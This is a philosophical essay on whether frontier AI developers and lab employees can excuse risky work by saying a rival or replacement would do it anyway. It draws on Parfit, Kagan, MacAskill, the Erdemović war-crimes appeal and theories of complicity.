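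But many of the dangers of AI are not overdetermined. If three companies each run an independent 10% risk of catastrophe, the total risk is 1 − 0.9³, or 27.1%. If one stops, the total risk falls to 19%. Each company therefore adds about eight percentage points, and a critic can object to what it does without relying on the set principle.

The principle also gives no clear answer when a group is larger than it has to be. Suppose a race between any two of the three companies would be hasty enough to cause a disaster. Preventing it would require two companies to stop, but any two would do, so there is no single smallest group. Parfit noticed a similar difficulty in a rescue where five people stand on a platform that needs the weight of only four.

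The set principle works much less well when the substitute has not yet acted. Suppose one company builds a system that kills people, and a second company would have built the same system if the first had refused. The second company has built nothing, so the set contains only the first company's act, and the victims would have died without that act. A critic could try adding the second company to the group because it was willing to build. But it would then belong to a group of wrongdoers because of something it never did, and whether the first company acted wrongly would depend on what the second was willing to do.

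Parfit applied the principle to a case of pre-emption, where one cause produces an effect before another can. One man poisons a victim, and a second man kills the victim before the poison can work. But the poisoner has already acted, whereas George's rival has only applied for a job. A competitor that has bought its chips and half-trained its model is somewhere in between. The more the substitute has already done, the easier it is to apply Parfit's principle. Oddly, then, the better a developer's evidence that a rival is about to build the same thing, the more their situation resembles that of the two killers.

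Philosophers have attacked the set principle even in the case for which Parfit designed it. *The Second Mistake in Moral Mathematics* reports Eggleston's objection that Parfit ends up treating mere participation as morally important. Parfit had rejected this idea in discussing credit. He argued that if four people can save a hundred miners and a fifth joins them, the fifth cannot claim to have saved twenty, and would do better to save ten people somewhere else. If the fifth rescuer earns no credit for joining a group that doesn't need him, it is not obvious why a killer's act should be wrong because he joined a group that could have killed without him.

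Petersson (2018), in *Over-Determined Harms and Harmless Pluralities*, argues that the group makes no difference either. He imagines that a journal rejects his paper after both reviewers recommend rejection, though one recommendation would have been enough. By Parfit's principle the reviewers together harmed him, because he would have been better off if neither had recommended rejection. But if they had not *both* recommended it, one of them still would have, and the journal would still have rejected the paper. Similarly, if the three companies had not all released their models, one or two of them probably would have, and the criminal would still have had his instructions. Petersson concludes that we should stop calling such groups harmful, though he thinks their members may be responsible in other ways.

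His objection is good if we are predicting what would have happened, but weaker if we are asking what the companies could have done, since all three could have held back by agreement or under a law. This doesn't settle whether they would share a wrong for failing to do so.

Parfit soon gave up the set principle. In an unfinished draft, *What We Together Do* (1988), he wrote that "the mistake was mine" and that we never need to appeal to the effects of what people do together. He now distinguished two meanings of "wrong". An act is objectively wrong if the agent ought not to do it given all the facts, and subjectively wrong if he ought not to do it given what he has reason to believe. The killers together do something objectively wrong, but neither does so individually. We blame them for subjective wrongness. If neither knows about the other, each has every reason to think that he is about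 to end a man's life, which makes his act subjectively wrong. If they have conspired, each one's agreement to the plan made the other more likely to shoot.

This explanation is simpler than the set principle, but it doesn't apply to a developer who knows about the substitute. A killer who didn't know that someone else was about to shoot can't use that fact as a defence, because he learned it only afterwards. Frontier developers, however, cite their rivals in advance as a reason for building.

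### The chance of making the difference

Few developers can be certain what their rivals will do, and a consequentialist can make use of that uncertainty. Kagan (2011) shows how in *Do I Make a Difference?*, with the example of a customer buying a chicken. The butcher orders another crate of 25 chickens only after selling about 25, so most customers have no effect on how many chickens the farm raises and kills. If the shop sells exactly 25 in a day, however, each of the 25 customers has made a difference, because the butcher would not have placed the order if any one of them had stayed away. If it sells 67, none of them has, because 66 sales would also have led to two orders.

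A customer who has no idea how many people will buy chickens that day has one chance in 25 of making this difference. If he does make it, 25 more chickens suffer:

1/25 × 25 chickens = 1 chicken

On average, then, buying a chicken causes as much suffering as if the butcher had ordered one bird just for that customer. Kagan says that a single purchase might make a difference. He assumes that a factory-farmed chicken suffers more than the customer enjoys the meal, and concludes that the customer should not buy it.

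The same method works for a developer who expects a substitute. Take a company whose system carries a one-in-ten risk of killing everyone, or 800 million expected deaths, and suppose it is 95% sure that if it refused, someone else would build an equally dangerous system just as soon. There is then a 5% chance that nobody would, and that refusing would remove the danger:

0.05 × 800 million = 40 million expected deaths

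If the company is 99.9% sure of a substitute, the figure is still 800,000. Parfit thought it a mistake to dismiss such small chances when the stakes are high. A nuclear engineer should think about a one-in-a-million chance of killing a million people, even though nobody need think about the same chance of killing one.

Refusing might also deprive the world of the good the system would have done. But the world loses that good only if no substitute appears, so the same 5% applies to it. When a rival is 95% likely to step in, the expected harm and the expected good of building both shrink to a twentieth, so a system that would do more harm than good without rivals still does more expected harm than good. The developer's profits do not shrink, because refusing gives them up for certain. A likely substitute can therefore tip the balance towards building only if we weigh private gain against the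 remaining danger, and few people would accept that when the danger is 40 million deaths.

This calculation is less secure than Kagan's. His customer doesn't need to know the size of the crate. If the butcher orders 100 birds at a time, the customer's chance of triggering an order falls to one in 100, but the order is four times as large, so the expected effect of a purchase is still one chicken. With AI, the catastrophe doesn't grow as the chance that nobody else would build the system shrinks, so the expected harm of building falls towards zero. A critic who uses this argument therefore needs to estimate how likely a substitute is.

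Budolfson (2018), in *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism*, argues that the appeal to expected results fails even for ordinary consumers. According to *Nefsky on Tiny Chances and Tiny Differences* (2020), his point is that people may learn that buffers in a supply chain, such as stock that goes to waste, make their purchases much less likely to affect production than a simple average suggests. Developers might similarly argue that demand for AI is so strong, and so many companies are competing to meet it, that one company's withdrawal would have almost no effect. Given the figure of 800,000 expected deaths, they would need very strong evidence for this.

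Sometimes an act has no chance of making a difference. Kagan imagines a customer who has proof that the butcher orders chickens in crates of exactly 25 and that other people will buy exactly 66 today. His purchase will bring the total to 67, which won't change the butcher's order. Kagan accepts that a consequentialist has no objection to the purchase unless it encourages other people to eat chicken. A developer would be in the same position if it released an exact copy of a dangerous model that anyone could already download, and the copy brought the model no new users.

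*When is inefficacy objectionable*, a 2020 blog post, defends this result, arguing that if other people are certain to cause the harm whatever I do, the fault lies with them and not with a moral theory that lets me off. That seems right about someone who stays at home because a protest is bound to fail, but it is harder to accept about someone who joins in the harm. In the two killers' case, suppose that each man knows the other will fire and that they have made no agreement. On the view in Parfit's 1988 draft, we could blame them only for their motives, such as wanting to shield each other from responsibility for the death. *Overdetermination and Obligation* goes further and suggests that intentions determine whether such an act is wrong at all.

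A developer who sincerely wants to protect people would probably pass a test of intentions, whatever its systems did. But the man X and Y killed might not think their intentions were the main thing wrong with what they did to him. Each of them shot him, and to say that each wronged him by doing so, we would have to give up the idea that people can wrong us only by leaving us worse off.

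## Whether people are wronged when a substitute would have harmed them anyway

The principle that an act wrongs nobody unless it leaves someone worse off usually rests on what philosophers call the counterfactual comparative account of harm. On this account, an act harms you if your life as a whole goes worse than it would have gone had the agent not done it, and the size of the harm is the difference between the two.

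The account handles many cases better than the simpler idea that harming people means making them worse off than they were before. A surgeon who amputates an infected foot leaves the patient worse off than she was before, but better off than she would have been without the operation, so on balance he has not harmed her. The account also explains why a painless death is bad for the person who dies. A man who dies in his sleep at forty feels nothing, but he loses the decades he would otherwise have had.

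### A killer in reserve

The account has a problem when a substitute is waiting. Suppose Ames has a grudge against Clara, who is thirty and healthy, and plans to shoot her at noon. Bell, who has his own grudge against her, is standing across the street with a rifle and will shoot her a minute later if she is still alive. Ames kills Clara, and Bell goes home without firing.

This is a case of pre-emption, because Ames shot Clara before Bell could. If Ames had stayed at home, Clara would have died at 12:01, so on the counterfactual account he deprived her of one minute of life. Bell deprived her of nothing, since he did nothing to her. Clara has lost perhaps fifty years, yet the account implies that neither man harmed her by more than a minute, which is less harm than a thief would have done by taking her car.

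A defender of the account can reply that Bell might have missed or lost his nerve. If there was a 5% chance of that, Ames took away Clara's 5% chance of fifty more years. This is true, and it would be enough to condemn most real killers. But this explanation implies that what Ames did to Clara becomes less serious as Bell's aim improves, and hardly matters at all if Bell is a perfect marksman. Most people will be more confident that this is false than that any theory of harm is true.

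One repair is to stop comparing what happened with what would have happened otherwise. On a causal account, you harm people if you cause them to suffer something bad, such as pain, injury or death. Ames's bullet killed Clara and Bell never fired, so Ames harmed her. The account needs a notion of cause that doesn't depend on what would have happened without the shot, or Bell's presence will again imply that Ames didn't harm Clara. The usual method is to trace the process that led to her death. An unbroken chain of events runs from Ames's finger to Clara's death, and none runs from Bell's. A developer whose system killed people would likewise have harmed them, however many rivals were about to build the same thing.

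Causal accounts have difficulty explaining why death is a harm. Dead people are not in pain, and it is hard to explain what is bad about being dead without mentioning the life they would otherwise have had. That explanation again compares what happened with what would have happened otherwise, and with Bell across the street, Clara would have had only one more minute if Ames had spared her. A defender of replaceability can also accept that Ames harmed her and ask why the harm should count for much in deciding what to do, since sparing her would have benefited her so little.

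Another repair is to locate the harm in what people do together. Clara would have lived if Ames and Bell had both stayed away, so perhaps they harmed her as a pair, though neither did alone. Parfit's set principle, which he later gave up, was an attempt of this kind. Besides its trouble with substitutes who have not yet acted, the group account makes Clara's complaint strangely indirect, because Ames, who shot her, would have wronged her as one member of a pair.

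### Rights without losses

A more direct reply is that people can wrong us without harming us. Suppose a stranger picks the lock of your house while you are on holiday, sleeps in your bed for a week, fixes a dripping tap and leaves everything else as it was. You are slightly better off, but he has still wronged you, because it was up to you to decide who slept there.

Clara's right not to be killed can work in the same way. She holds it against each other person separately, so Ames and Bell each have a duty not to shoot her. Bell's readiness to break his duty doesn't release Ames from his. On this view, premise 3 of the replaceability defence is false, and the equal-replacement version cannot show that a developer wrongs nobody, however good the forecast about rivals is.

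Ames can violate Clara's right by taking only a minute of her life, so one might ask what the right is for. The best answer is that it protects the length of her life and also gives her authority over it. That authority also explains why she can waive the right. The captives who beg Jim to shoot one of them have arguably waived theirs, which is partly why his shot seems so different from Ames's.

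The rights reply is less straightforward when an act only creates a risk. Every driver exposes pedestrians to a tiny chance of death without asking them, and hardly anyone thinks that each journey violates their rights. A right against all risk would forbid nearly everything, so there must be some level of risk that people may impose on others. Philosophers disagree about where the limit lies, but a one-in-ten chance of death clearly exceeds it. An act that creates a new risk for people while removing a larger one is harder to judge.

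### MacAskill's two conditions

MacAskill defends taking controversial jobs to give the money away, and he argues from something close to the counterfactual account. He asks which careers are ethically preferable rather than which are permissible. He sets aside what he calls reprehensible careers, including those of hit men and concentration camp guards, so his argument doesn't help Ames. For less extreme jobs, he describes two conditions under which harm doesn't rule the job out.

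The first is that taking the job makes none of its supposed victims worse off and some of them better off. His example is Sophie, an engineer who could work for an oil company and donate much of her pay. The company's emissions harm everyone a little, but someone else would do the work if she didn't. She would probably cause no more emissions than that person, and perhaps fewer, since she cares about the damage. MacAskill says that if the world's worst-off people understood the facts, they would all ask her to take the job, because they have some chance of gaining from it and no risk of losing. He contrasts her with a surgeon who kills a patient who would otherwise have lived, to give his organs to five others.

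Often, though, a replacement harms different people. A trader who speculates on wheat will make other trades than her substitute would have made, so some poor families will go short who would otherwise have been spared. MacAskill thinks her job can still be preferable if the harm is a foreseen but unintended side effect and enough good comes of it. How much good is enough depends on what the substitute would have done:

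- If she does less harm than the substitute, she is like someone who diverts a runaway trolley from a track with five people on it to a track with one. MacAskill holds that this gives her a reason to take the job even if she donates nothing extra.
- If she does as much harm or more, she is like a pilot who bombs an ammunition factory to shorten a war, knowing that civilians nearby will die. The good must then be much greater than the harm. Killing 100 civilians as a side effect of saving 101 others would not be right.

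Only the first condition removes the victims' complaint about harm. Under the second, the trader has left some people worse off. The benefit to others may justify what she did, but it doesn't compensate those people for their loss.

MacAskill tests his view on Oskar Schindler, who ran factories that made mess kits and later ammunition for the Nazis, and used the profits to save the lives of 1,200 Jews. Schindler deliberately ran the factories less efficiently than a replacement would have. MacAskill argues that anyone who objects to such work because of the harm it does has to explain why Schindler is so widely admired. That is a fair challenge to a critic who thinks one must never contribute to a harmful enterprise, but the example offers less support to frontier developers. Schindler reduced the harm by doing the job badly, and a developer who did the same would not stay at the frontier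 for long. Its systems have to be about as capable as its rivals', so it has to reduce harm in some other way.

### The same victims or different ones

Human extinction is an exception to the rule that replacement changes who gets hurt. An AI system that killed everyone would kill the same eight billion people whichever company built it, apart from births and deaths if one company took longer than another. A developer who lowers the total risk of extinction therefore improves the prospects of everyone now alive. The developer meets MacAskill's first condition for that danger, and nobody can object, as the poor families might to the wheat trader, that it has shifted the danger from other people to them.

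That objection is still strong for lesser harms, as in the imagined case of the hospital whose computers a criminal shut down with the careful company's model. People hurt by the model that reaches the market would often have been unharmed if the rival's model had been released instead. The equal-replacement version gives the developer no good answer to them. If the total harm is the same either way, the developer has in effect diverted a trolley from one person to another for no gain. The developer might cite its products' benefits, but a substitute would have supplied most of those too, so only the extra benefits count.

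Even with extinction, the fact that the victims are the same doesn't show that they would have died anyway. Take the invented figures of a 10% risk of catastrophe from a careful company's system and 15% from a careless rival's. Assume that the rival drops out if the careful company builds, and that whether one system would prove deadly is independent of whether the other would. There are then four possibilities:

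| | Rival's system would be safe | Rival's system would kill everyone |
|---|---|---|
| **Careful company's system is safe** | 76.5% | 13.5% |
| **Careful company's system kills everyone** | 8.5% | 1.5% |

If the careful company builds, it has a 13.5% chance of saving everyone and an 8.5% chance of killing everyone when they would otherwise have lived, so it lowers the total risk by five points. But if its system does kill everyone, there is an 85% chance (8.5 out of 10) that the rival's system would have been safe. So "they would have died anyway" would usually be false of the people the company killed. The same is true if the substitute is equally dangerous. If each system carries an independent 10% risk, nine in ten of the catastrophes the developer causes would not have happened without it.

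The figures look better for the developer if the danger comes mainly from the technology rather than from who builds it. If careless engineers would also have failed with any system that careful engineers fail with, the 8.5% falls to zero. Nobody knows how strongly the two failures would be correlated.

A developer can reply that it could act only on the odds, and that it improved them for everybody. This seems reasonable. If a patient dies under a good surgeon, her family cannot complain that a less skilled one would probably have saved her. But premise 2 says that building leaves nobody worse off, and the developer can claim at most that it left nobody with worse chances.

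Timing gives people a further complaint. The minute that Ames took from Clara is trivial, but a year would not be. Suppose a developer and its substitute would build equally dangerous systems, each with a 10% risk of killing everyone, and the developer finishes a year sooner. Even if the substitute's system was certain to fail whenever the developer's did, everyone who would have lived through that year has a one-in-ten chance of losing it:

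0.10 × 8 billion people × 1 year = 800 million years of life

That is as much life as 20 million people would lose by each dying 40 years early. The true figure is slightly lower, because some people would have died during the year anyway. So a year's delay would matter even if nobody used it for safety research.

Some developers would answer that gaining a year also has benefits if things go well. Roughly 60 million people die each year, and a system that cured the major diseases a year sooner would save some of them. With a 90% chance of success, it would have to give about 44 million people, nearly three-quarters of those who die in a year, another 20 years each to make up for the 800 million years. People who expect superintelligence to transform medicine within months may think this possible. But that would mean their company makes an enormous difference, which is hard to reconcile with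 the argument that someone else would do the same work anyway.

### Asking the killer to stop

Some critics of the frontier companies argue that if someone is killing them and their friends, they may ask that person to stop, and that "somebody else would do it if I didn't" is no answer.

Developers and their supporters object to the word "killing". No frontier company wants anyone to die, and a fairer comparison might be a dangerous operation on a patient who is already gravely ill, which could kill her but lowers her overall chance of dying. The critics reply that a surgeon who operated on a conscious patient without her agreement would have wronged her, even if the operation was in her interest, and that hardly any of the eight billion people exposed to AI have agreed to the risk. Supporters can say that getting everyone's consent is impossible, and that governments impose some risks on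 whole populations to protect them. But governments have some authority to do this that private companies lack.

The request to stop is reasonable even when a substitute would do equal harm. Clara can say "don't shoot" to Ames and then to Bell. Each man has a duty to comply, and neither can cite the other as a reason for ignoring her. She may gain only a minute if Ames alone complies, but she was asking him to respect her right, and he could have done that whatever Bell did.

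It is less clear that people would make the request if they believed the safer-developer version. If a company's withdrawal would raise everyone's risk of death from 10% to 15%, a well-informed person who asked it to stop would be asking for a worse chance of survival. Some would ask anyway because they object to anyone gambling with their lives, while others would want the company to carry on. MacAskill's test requires that every person affected would ask for the job to be done. With eight billion people affected, the test would probably fail, even if building was in each person's interest. The developer would then need to explain why it may override those who refuse. It could answer that stopping would endanger everyone else, but the strength of that answer depends on the evidence that the developer lowers the risk.

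### The soldier at Branjevo farm

In some real cases, the victims would almost certainly have died anyway, though courts seldom rule on such cases. The International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia (ICTY), the United Nations court that tried crimes from the wars there in the 1990s, decided one when a soldier named Dražen Erdemović appealed against his sentence.

ICTY's *Prosecutor v. Dražen Erdemović, Judgement* (1997) describes a mass killing on 16 July 1995, days after the Bosnian Serb army captured the town of Srebrenica. Erdemović, then 23, and seven other members of his unit went under orders to Branjevo farm, near Pilica. About 20 buses arrived, each carrying some 60 Muslim men and boys. Military police took them off in groups of ten and lined them up in a field with their backs to the squad, which shot them. Between ten in the morning and about three in the afternoon, some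 1,200 people were killed. Erdemović believed he had killed about 70 of them. He testified that he had refused at first and was told, "stand up, line up with them and we will kill you too". He said he was also afraid for his wife and baby son.

The same day, a lieutenant colonel ordered the men to kill about 500 more prisoners in a public building in Pilica. Erdemović refused again, this time with the backing of three comrades, and took no part. Ninian Stephen, one of the five appeal judges, noted in *Separate and Dissenting Opinion of Judge Stephen* (1997) that other willing executioners were at hand and killed the 500. There was therefore strong evidence that others would have replaced Erdemović, since the men who would have shot his prisoners were standing next to him with loaded guns.

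Erdemović confessed when no authority was looking for him. He pleaded guilty to a crime against humanity, and in November 1996 a trial chamber sentenced him to ten years. The appeal judges then considered whether duress, here a threat of death, could be a complete defence to killing innocent people. They held, by three votes to two, that duress could only reduce the sentence of a soldier charged with a war crime or a crime against humanity.

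In a joint opinion for the ICTY, Gabrielle Kirk McDonald and Lal Chand Vohrah, two of the three judges in the majority, considered allowing a defence of duress when the victims would have died whatever the accused did. An Italian court had acquitted a man named Masetti, who organised the execution of two partisans on his battalion commander's orders, because it found that sacrificing his own life would not have saved them. McDonald and Vohrah rejected this reasoning as "strict utilitarian logic". They refused to weigh harms when innocent lives were at stake, and wanted soldiers and commanders to know that nobody who killed innocent people would escape conviction by pleading duress. They added that soldiers accept the risk of violent death as part of their work. They thought the law did not demand heroism of Erdemović, because a court could take the threat against him into account by giving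 him a light sentence or none.

They also thought the exception inconsistent. It would acquit a soldier who shot doomed prisoners to save himself but convict a man who shot a stranger to save his own child, although an ordinary person would find the threat to the child just as hard to resist. This is a good argument if duress excuses people because they are weak, since whether the victims were doomed doesn't affect how frightening a threat is. It is less convincing if the reason for the exception is that refusing would have saved nobody.

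Antonio Cassese, who presided over the appeal, took it in the latter way. Cassese (1997), in *Separate and Dissenting Opinion of Judge Cassese*, found four conditions for duress in earlier cases:

1. The accused faced an immediate threat of severe and irreparable harm to life or limb.
2. There was no adequate way to avert it.
3. The crime was not disproportionate to the threat.
4. The accused had not voluntarily brought the situation about.

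Killing usually fails the third condition, because a judge can hardly call one person's death a lesser evil than another's. But if the victims are certain to die anyway, the accused's refusal would save none of them and would add his own death. Cassese imagined a van driver who discovers on arrival that he has brought prisoners to their execution. The executioners tell him to shoot a prisoner or be shot himself, so that he will share their guilt and keep quiet. Cassese doubted that society could reasonably expect the driver to die when his death would save no one.

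Cassese found support in trials held after the Second World War. Courts refused the defence of duress when a soldier had chosen his own life over a prisoner's. They allowed it in principle when a squad would have carried out the killing with or without the accused, though they often disbelieved his story. Cassese admitted to serious misgivings about the facts behind most of the German acquittals. Stephen reasoned similarly, writing that on Erdemović's account the choice was between many deaths and the same deaths plus Erdemović's own. He compared it to the choice of a mountaineer who cuts the rope when the weight of a fallen companion is dragging him over a cliff.

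Both dissenters wanted a trial at which Erdemović could raise duress, not an immediate acquittal. Cassese said the judges should find out whether he had joined a unit that he knew, or should have known, was intent on such crimes.

The appeal judges did send the case back, for the separate reason that Erdemović had not properly understood his plea. He then pleaded guilty to a violation of the laws or customs of war. In ICTY's *Prosecutor v. Dražen Erdemović, Sentencing Judgement* (1998), a new trial chamber accepted that he had run a real risk of being killed if he disobeyed, which the original chamber had considered unproven. It also held against him that he had gone on killing for most of the day, however reluctant he was at the start. It sentenced him to five years, two fewer than the prosecution and defence had jointly recommended. According to International Crimes Database's *The Prosecutor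 v. Dražen Erdemović*, neither side appealed, and he went to Norway to serve the sentence.

### Duress and replaceability

Erdemović could say that he would have died if he had refused, and that the prisoners would have died whatever he did. These are different claims, and it helps to imagine a case in which he could make only one of them.

Even Cassese and Stephen, the judges most favourable to Erdemović, did not treat replaceability as a defence in itself. Both required a threat, so they would have given no defence to a volunteer who joined the squad for the pay, reasoning that the others would shoot everyone whether he came or not. Cassese also thought that duress might never succeed where the threat was real but the prisoners would have gone free if the threatened man had refused. Replaceability mattered to the two judges because it meant that Erdemović could save only his own life, which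 he had a strong reason to do, whereas the volunteer would gain only his pay.

Erdemović's final sentence fits this reading. The ICTY chamber gave many reasons for leniency, including his age, his remorse, his help to investigators and the duress he was under. It did not list that others would have shot the same men, although Erdemović had told the court that refusing would have changed nothing.

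Criminal law is an imperfect guide to who wrongs whom. The majority was partly trying to deter future killers, and a rule can be worth having as a deterrent even if it is unfair to a particular soldier. The dissenters did not deny that the prisoners had a complaint. Cassese mostly wrote of a soldier who "may be excused", which suggests there was a wrong to excuse, though he also spoke of choosing the lesser of two evils, which sounds more like a justification.

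As far as duress goes, a frontier developer is more like the volunteer than Erdemović. Founders who closed their companies would lose money, influence and work they care about, but nobody would shoot them. They also chose to enter the industry. They might answer that their lives are under threat, because a rival's system could kill them along with everyone else. But Erdemović stayed alive by obeying. If a rival would build an equally dangerous system just as soon, founders are in the same danger whether they build or refuse, and building gains them only what they earn and enjoy in the meantime. Building could save their lives, or anyone else's, only if it made the catastrophe less likely, which is the claim of the safer-developer version.

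## Taking a job at a frontier lab

Most people who could help build frontier AI face the choice as a job offer from an existing company, so they are closer to George than to a founder. They can use the replaceability defence at two levels. An engineer might say that the company would hire someone else if she refused, or that a rival would build the same system if her company did not. Either claim can be true without the other. A payroll clerk is easy to replace even at a company with no rivals, and an engineer with a rare skill may be irreplaceable even at a company whose competitors are about to release the same product.

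Some rough arithmetic connects the two. Suppose, with invented figures, that a company raises the risk of human extinction by one percentage point, or 80 million expected deaths. Suppose also that if a particular engineer turned it down, it would hire the next candidate and achieve one part in 10,000 less:

1/10,000 × 80 million = 8,000 expected deaths

The engineer's calculated impact is zero only if the company makes no difference to the world or the engineer makes no difference to the company. An engineer who is nearly replaceable can therefore still do a great deal of harm if the company does enough. If the company instead lowers the risk by one percentage point, the same calculation gives 8,000 lives saved.

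Employees who are individually replaceable may be hard to replace as a group. *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023), from the careers adviser 80,000 Hours, gives the example of OpenAI, whose board dismissed Sam Altman in autumn 2023. He regained control after employees threatened to leave. The board could hardly have replaced them all, even though it could have replaced almost any one of them.

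### Two accounts of complicity

If a frontier company does wrong, its employees may be complicit, meaning that they share responsibility for the wrong because they contribute to it or join in it. Complicity requires a wrong, so suppose for the sake of argument that the company is doing something wrong.

Kutz (2010), in *Complicitous Accountability*, holds everyone who took part in the Allied firebombing of Dresden in 1945 accountable for the firestorm, although there were so many aircraft that the city would have burned even if any one of them had stayed away. He holds them accountable because each had a participatory intention, an intention to do one's part in something a group does together. If I buy the wine for a picnic and you buy the cheese, either of us can say "we had a picnic". Pauer-Studer, in *Complicity and Conditions of Agency*, quotes the principle Kutz draws from this, that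 I answer for what we do together "independently of the actual difference I make."

Kutz's principle avoids the problem that substitutes posed for Parfit's set principle. George's rival has only applied for a job, so he hasn't joined the laboratory's work and isn't accountable for it. George would be accountable for the laboratory's gas as soon as he started work there, however willing the rival was to take his place.

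Employees often deny that they intend what their company does. Kutz imagines Miriam, who leans towards pacifism but works in a university laboratory on technology that the US Defense Department funds and will probably use in weapons. She says, "I only work in the lab." Kutz replies that her work makes sense only as part of the larger project. Pauer-Studer thinks this reply relies too much on psychology, because some people rationalise so well that they feel no tension. She would ask whether Miriam's description of her job is coherent given her institution's aims and rules, regardless of how comfortable Miriam feels.

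In *On Complicity and Compromise*, Lepora and Goodin (2013) count a person as complicit if she knowingly contributes to someone else's wrong, even if she doesn't join in, just as a householder can give money to a Boy Scout's project without joining the troop. But they treat complicity as a matter of degree. They argue that how much blame it deserves depends on how bad the wrong is, how responsible the contributor is for her own act, how much she contributes, and how far she shares the wrongdoer's purpose.

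Lepora and Goodin measure the size of a contribution partly by its centrality, which is the share of the possible ways the wrong might come about, weighted by probability, in which the contribution would be necessary. Suppose a lab could reach a dangerous system by several routes, and the routes that would require a particular engineer make up 5% of the total probability. The centrality of her contribution is then 0.05. A capable substitute lowers the figure, but only a perfect one would bring it to zero. Lepora and Goodin calculate centrality before the event, so a second assassin who fires in case the first one's gun jams has made a potentially essential contribution, even if the first shot turns out to be fatal.

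Kutz does not think being replaceable makes an employee less to blame, but Lepora and Goodin think it can. This difference matters more in some jobs than in others.

A capabilities engineer, whose work makes models more powerful, is complicit on either account, and Lepora and Goodin might call her something worse. Lepora and Goodin (2017), in a short summary of their book, distinguish accomplices from people who carry out a wrong together, each of whom bears full responsibility for it. *Lepora and Goodin on Complicity*, a commentary on the book, puts consultants who install a surveillance database for an oppressive regime in the second group. An engineer who trains a dangerous model seems to belong there too. If so, the availability of a substitute would not reduce her blame, because the grading by centrality is meant for accomplices. The book's verdict in its own example is milder, however.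 Two scientists work on a nuclear bomb, one helping to plan it and the other doing a technical job for pay, and the book calls both complicit.

A recruiter does not work on models, and many other people's decisions come between a successful interview and a catastrophe. Lepora and Goodin would count that distance in the recruiter's favour. But a recruiter who persuades several researchers with scarce skills to join may contribute more than any one of them. Kutz would give the recruiter no credit for the distance, since "I only fill vacancies" is the same kind of excuse as Miriam's.

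The safety researcher is the hardest case to judge. If the company's project is to build superintelligence with suitable safeguards, anyone who works on the safeguards has joined that project. She might reply that her own project is to make the technology less deadly whoever builds it, and that she works at a lab because the best models are there. This is believable if she publishes her results for competitors to use, and less so if most of her work goes into making a product more reliable. For Lepora and Goodin, knowing that her work helps the company is enough to require a justification, though they think a complicit act can still be right on balance.

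A review of Chiara Lepora and Robert E. Goodin's book *On Complicity and Compromise* recounts that a young soldier in a war-torn country asked Lepora, a doctor with Médecins Sans Frontières, whether he should use condoms when he raped women. She said yes, and wondered afterwards whether this made her complicit. Safety researchers at frontier labs hope they are similarly reducing the damage from something they cannot stop. But Lepora did not work for the soldier, and her advice did not help him find victims.

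### Carlsmith's reasons for joining Anthropic

Joe Carlsmith puts the chance of catastrophe at a double-digit percentage. When he announced that he was joining Anthropic, he wrote that the company itself has a serious chance of causing, or playing an important part in, human extinction or disempowerment, and that everyone who chooses to work there should face this directly.

He took the job because he thought that helping to write Claude's constitution might be the most useful thing he could do. A good objection, which he raised himself, is that most of the danger from misaligned AI probably comes from systems that disobey their instructions, and better instructions won't help with those. He gave this some weight but still thought the work was worth trying.

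Carlsmith believes that Anthropic does more good than harm, though he is less sure than he would like. But he says this question does not settle whether he should work there. To a first approximation, an employee strengthens whatever the institution is doing, so someone who joins a harmful one should expect to do harm. However, an employee's particular work can also do good, which may outweigh that harm.

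The invented figures show how this could happen. By joining a company that raises extinction risk by one percentage point, a researcher adds 8,000 expected deaths. If her own work lowers the total risk by more than one in a million, it prevents more than 8,000 expected deaths, and the world is safer because she took the job. Likewise, a company that makes the world safer can employ people whose own work makes it more dangerous. This seems right as a point about results, but nobody can measure a one-in-a-million change in extinction risk, so the researcher could be wrong about her effect for her whole career without finding out.

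She also has to apply the replacement argument to both the good and the harm she does. If another candidate would have done nearly the same safety research, most of the good would have happened anyway. She can discount the harm and still take credit for the good only if she would use the post very differently from the next person. Carlsmith makes a claim of this kind, since he thinks his background especially suits him to the work.

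He accepts that good results may not be enough to make such a job permissible. He does not try to settle that question, and relies on a strong intuition that some safety researchers he knows, including Evan Hubinger, are right to work where they do. The intuition has some value, but most people find it hard to conclude that colleagues they admire are doing something wrong.

### Objections to safety work inside the labs

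Some critics think that even safety researchers at frontier labs do net harm. Remmelt Ellen gives four reasons in *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research at AGI labs* (2024).

Ellen doubts that the research can succeed. She thinks researchers looking for a general way to contain the models will never catch up, because other engineers keep making the models more complex and connecting them to more of the outside world. The post gives little argument for this. If she is right, that is a reason to give up such research in universities as well as at frontier labs.

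The next reason is that safety research is hard to separate from progress in capabilities. Techniques for inspecting and controlling models also help companies sell them, and research into dangerous abilities can inspire other people to build them. There is good evidence for at least the commercial effect. 80,000 Hours cites reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and developers train it to give answers like the ones rated highly. This made models easier to control and arguably sped up the whole field. The organisation still guesses that much alignment research reduces risk overall, though it says people disagree strongly about which research does.

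Ellen also argues that competition changes the work safety staff do. Google merged DeepMind with its Brain team to do more commercial research, and OpenAI set up a company and partnered with Microsoft. A manager under competitive pressure can move a researcher onto work she never signed up for, and she must then do it or lose her job. 80,000 Hours has heard of something similar during hiring, with companies encouraging applicants for risk-reducing roles to try out for other roles.

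Ellen's last reason is "safety-washing". A lab that looks serious about safety finds it easier to recruit idealistic engineers, lobby politicians and attract customers. This objection applies even to a researcher who does excellent work, because a better reputation makes her presence more reassuring.

A commenter on Ellen's post replied with the safer-developer version of the replaceability defence, applied to individual employees. The commenter argued that if safety-minded people refuse these jobs, less skilled and less concerned people will take them, and the safety-washing will continue almost as effectively. The commenter even recommended capabilities jobs to people who worry about extinction, partly because colleagues can easily dismiss a warning from someone whose job is to give warnings.

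Ellen answered that the choice should not be treated as an individual one. If careers advisers stopped recommending the labs, a whole community would see that the work needed restricting, and Ellen would prefer the labs to hire less talented people who looked less trustworthy. Hiring them would make safety-washing harder, but it would also make the safety research worse, which is a serious drawback unless Ellen is right that the research cannot succeed. 80,000 Hours told Ellen that it disagreed, and that a lab job, even outside safety, could be the best career step for some of its readers.

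### Rules for people who may be mistaken

80,000 Hours nevertheless advises readers to avoid most lab jobs, including engineering that makes models more powerful, human resources and communications, unless they trust the company's leaders enough to want it to succeed. The exceptions are some roles in safety research, governance and information security, which it recommends. It also rejects the excuse that someone else would do the work. A company normally offers a job to the candidate it expects to do it best, so if the work is harmful, that person would probably do more harm than a replacement. Common sense also counts against doing harmful work oneself, even if it would get done anyway.

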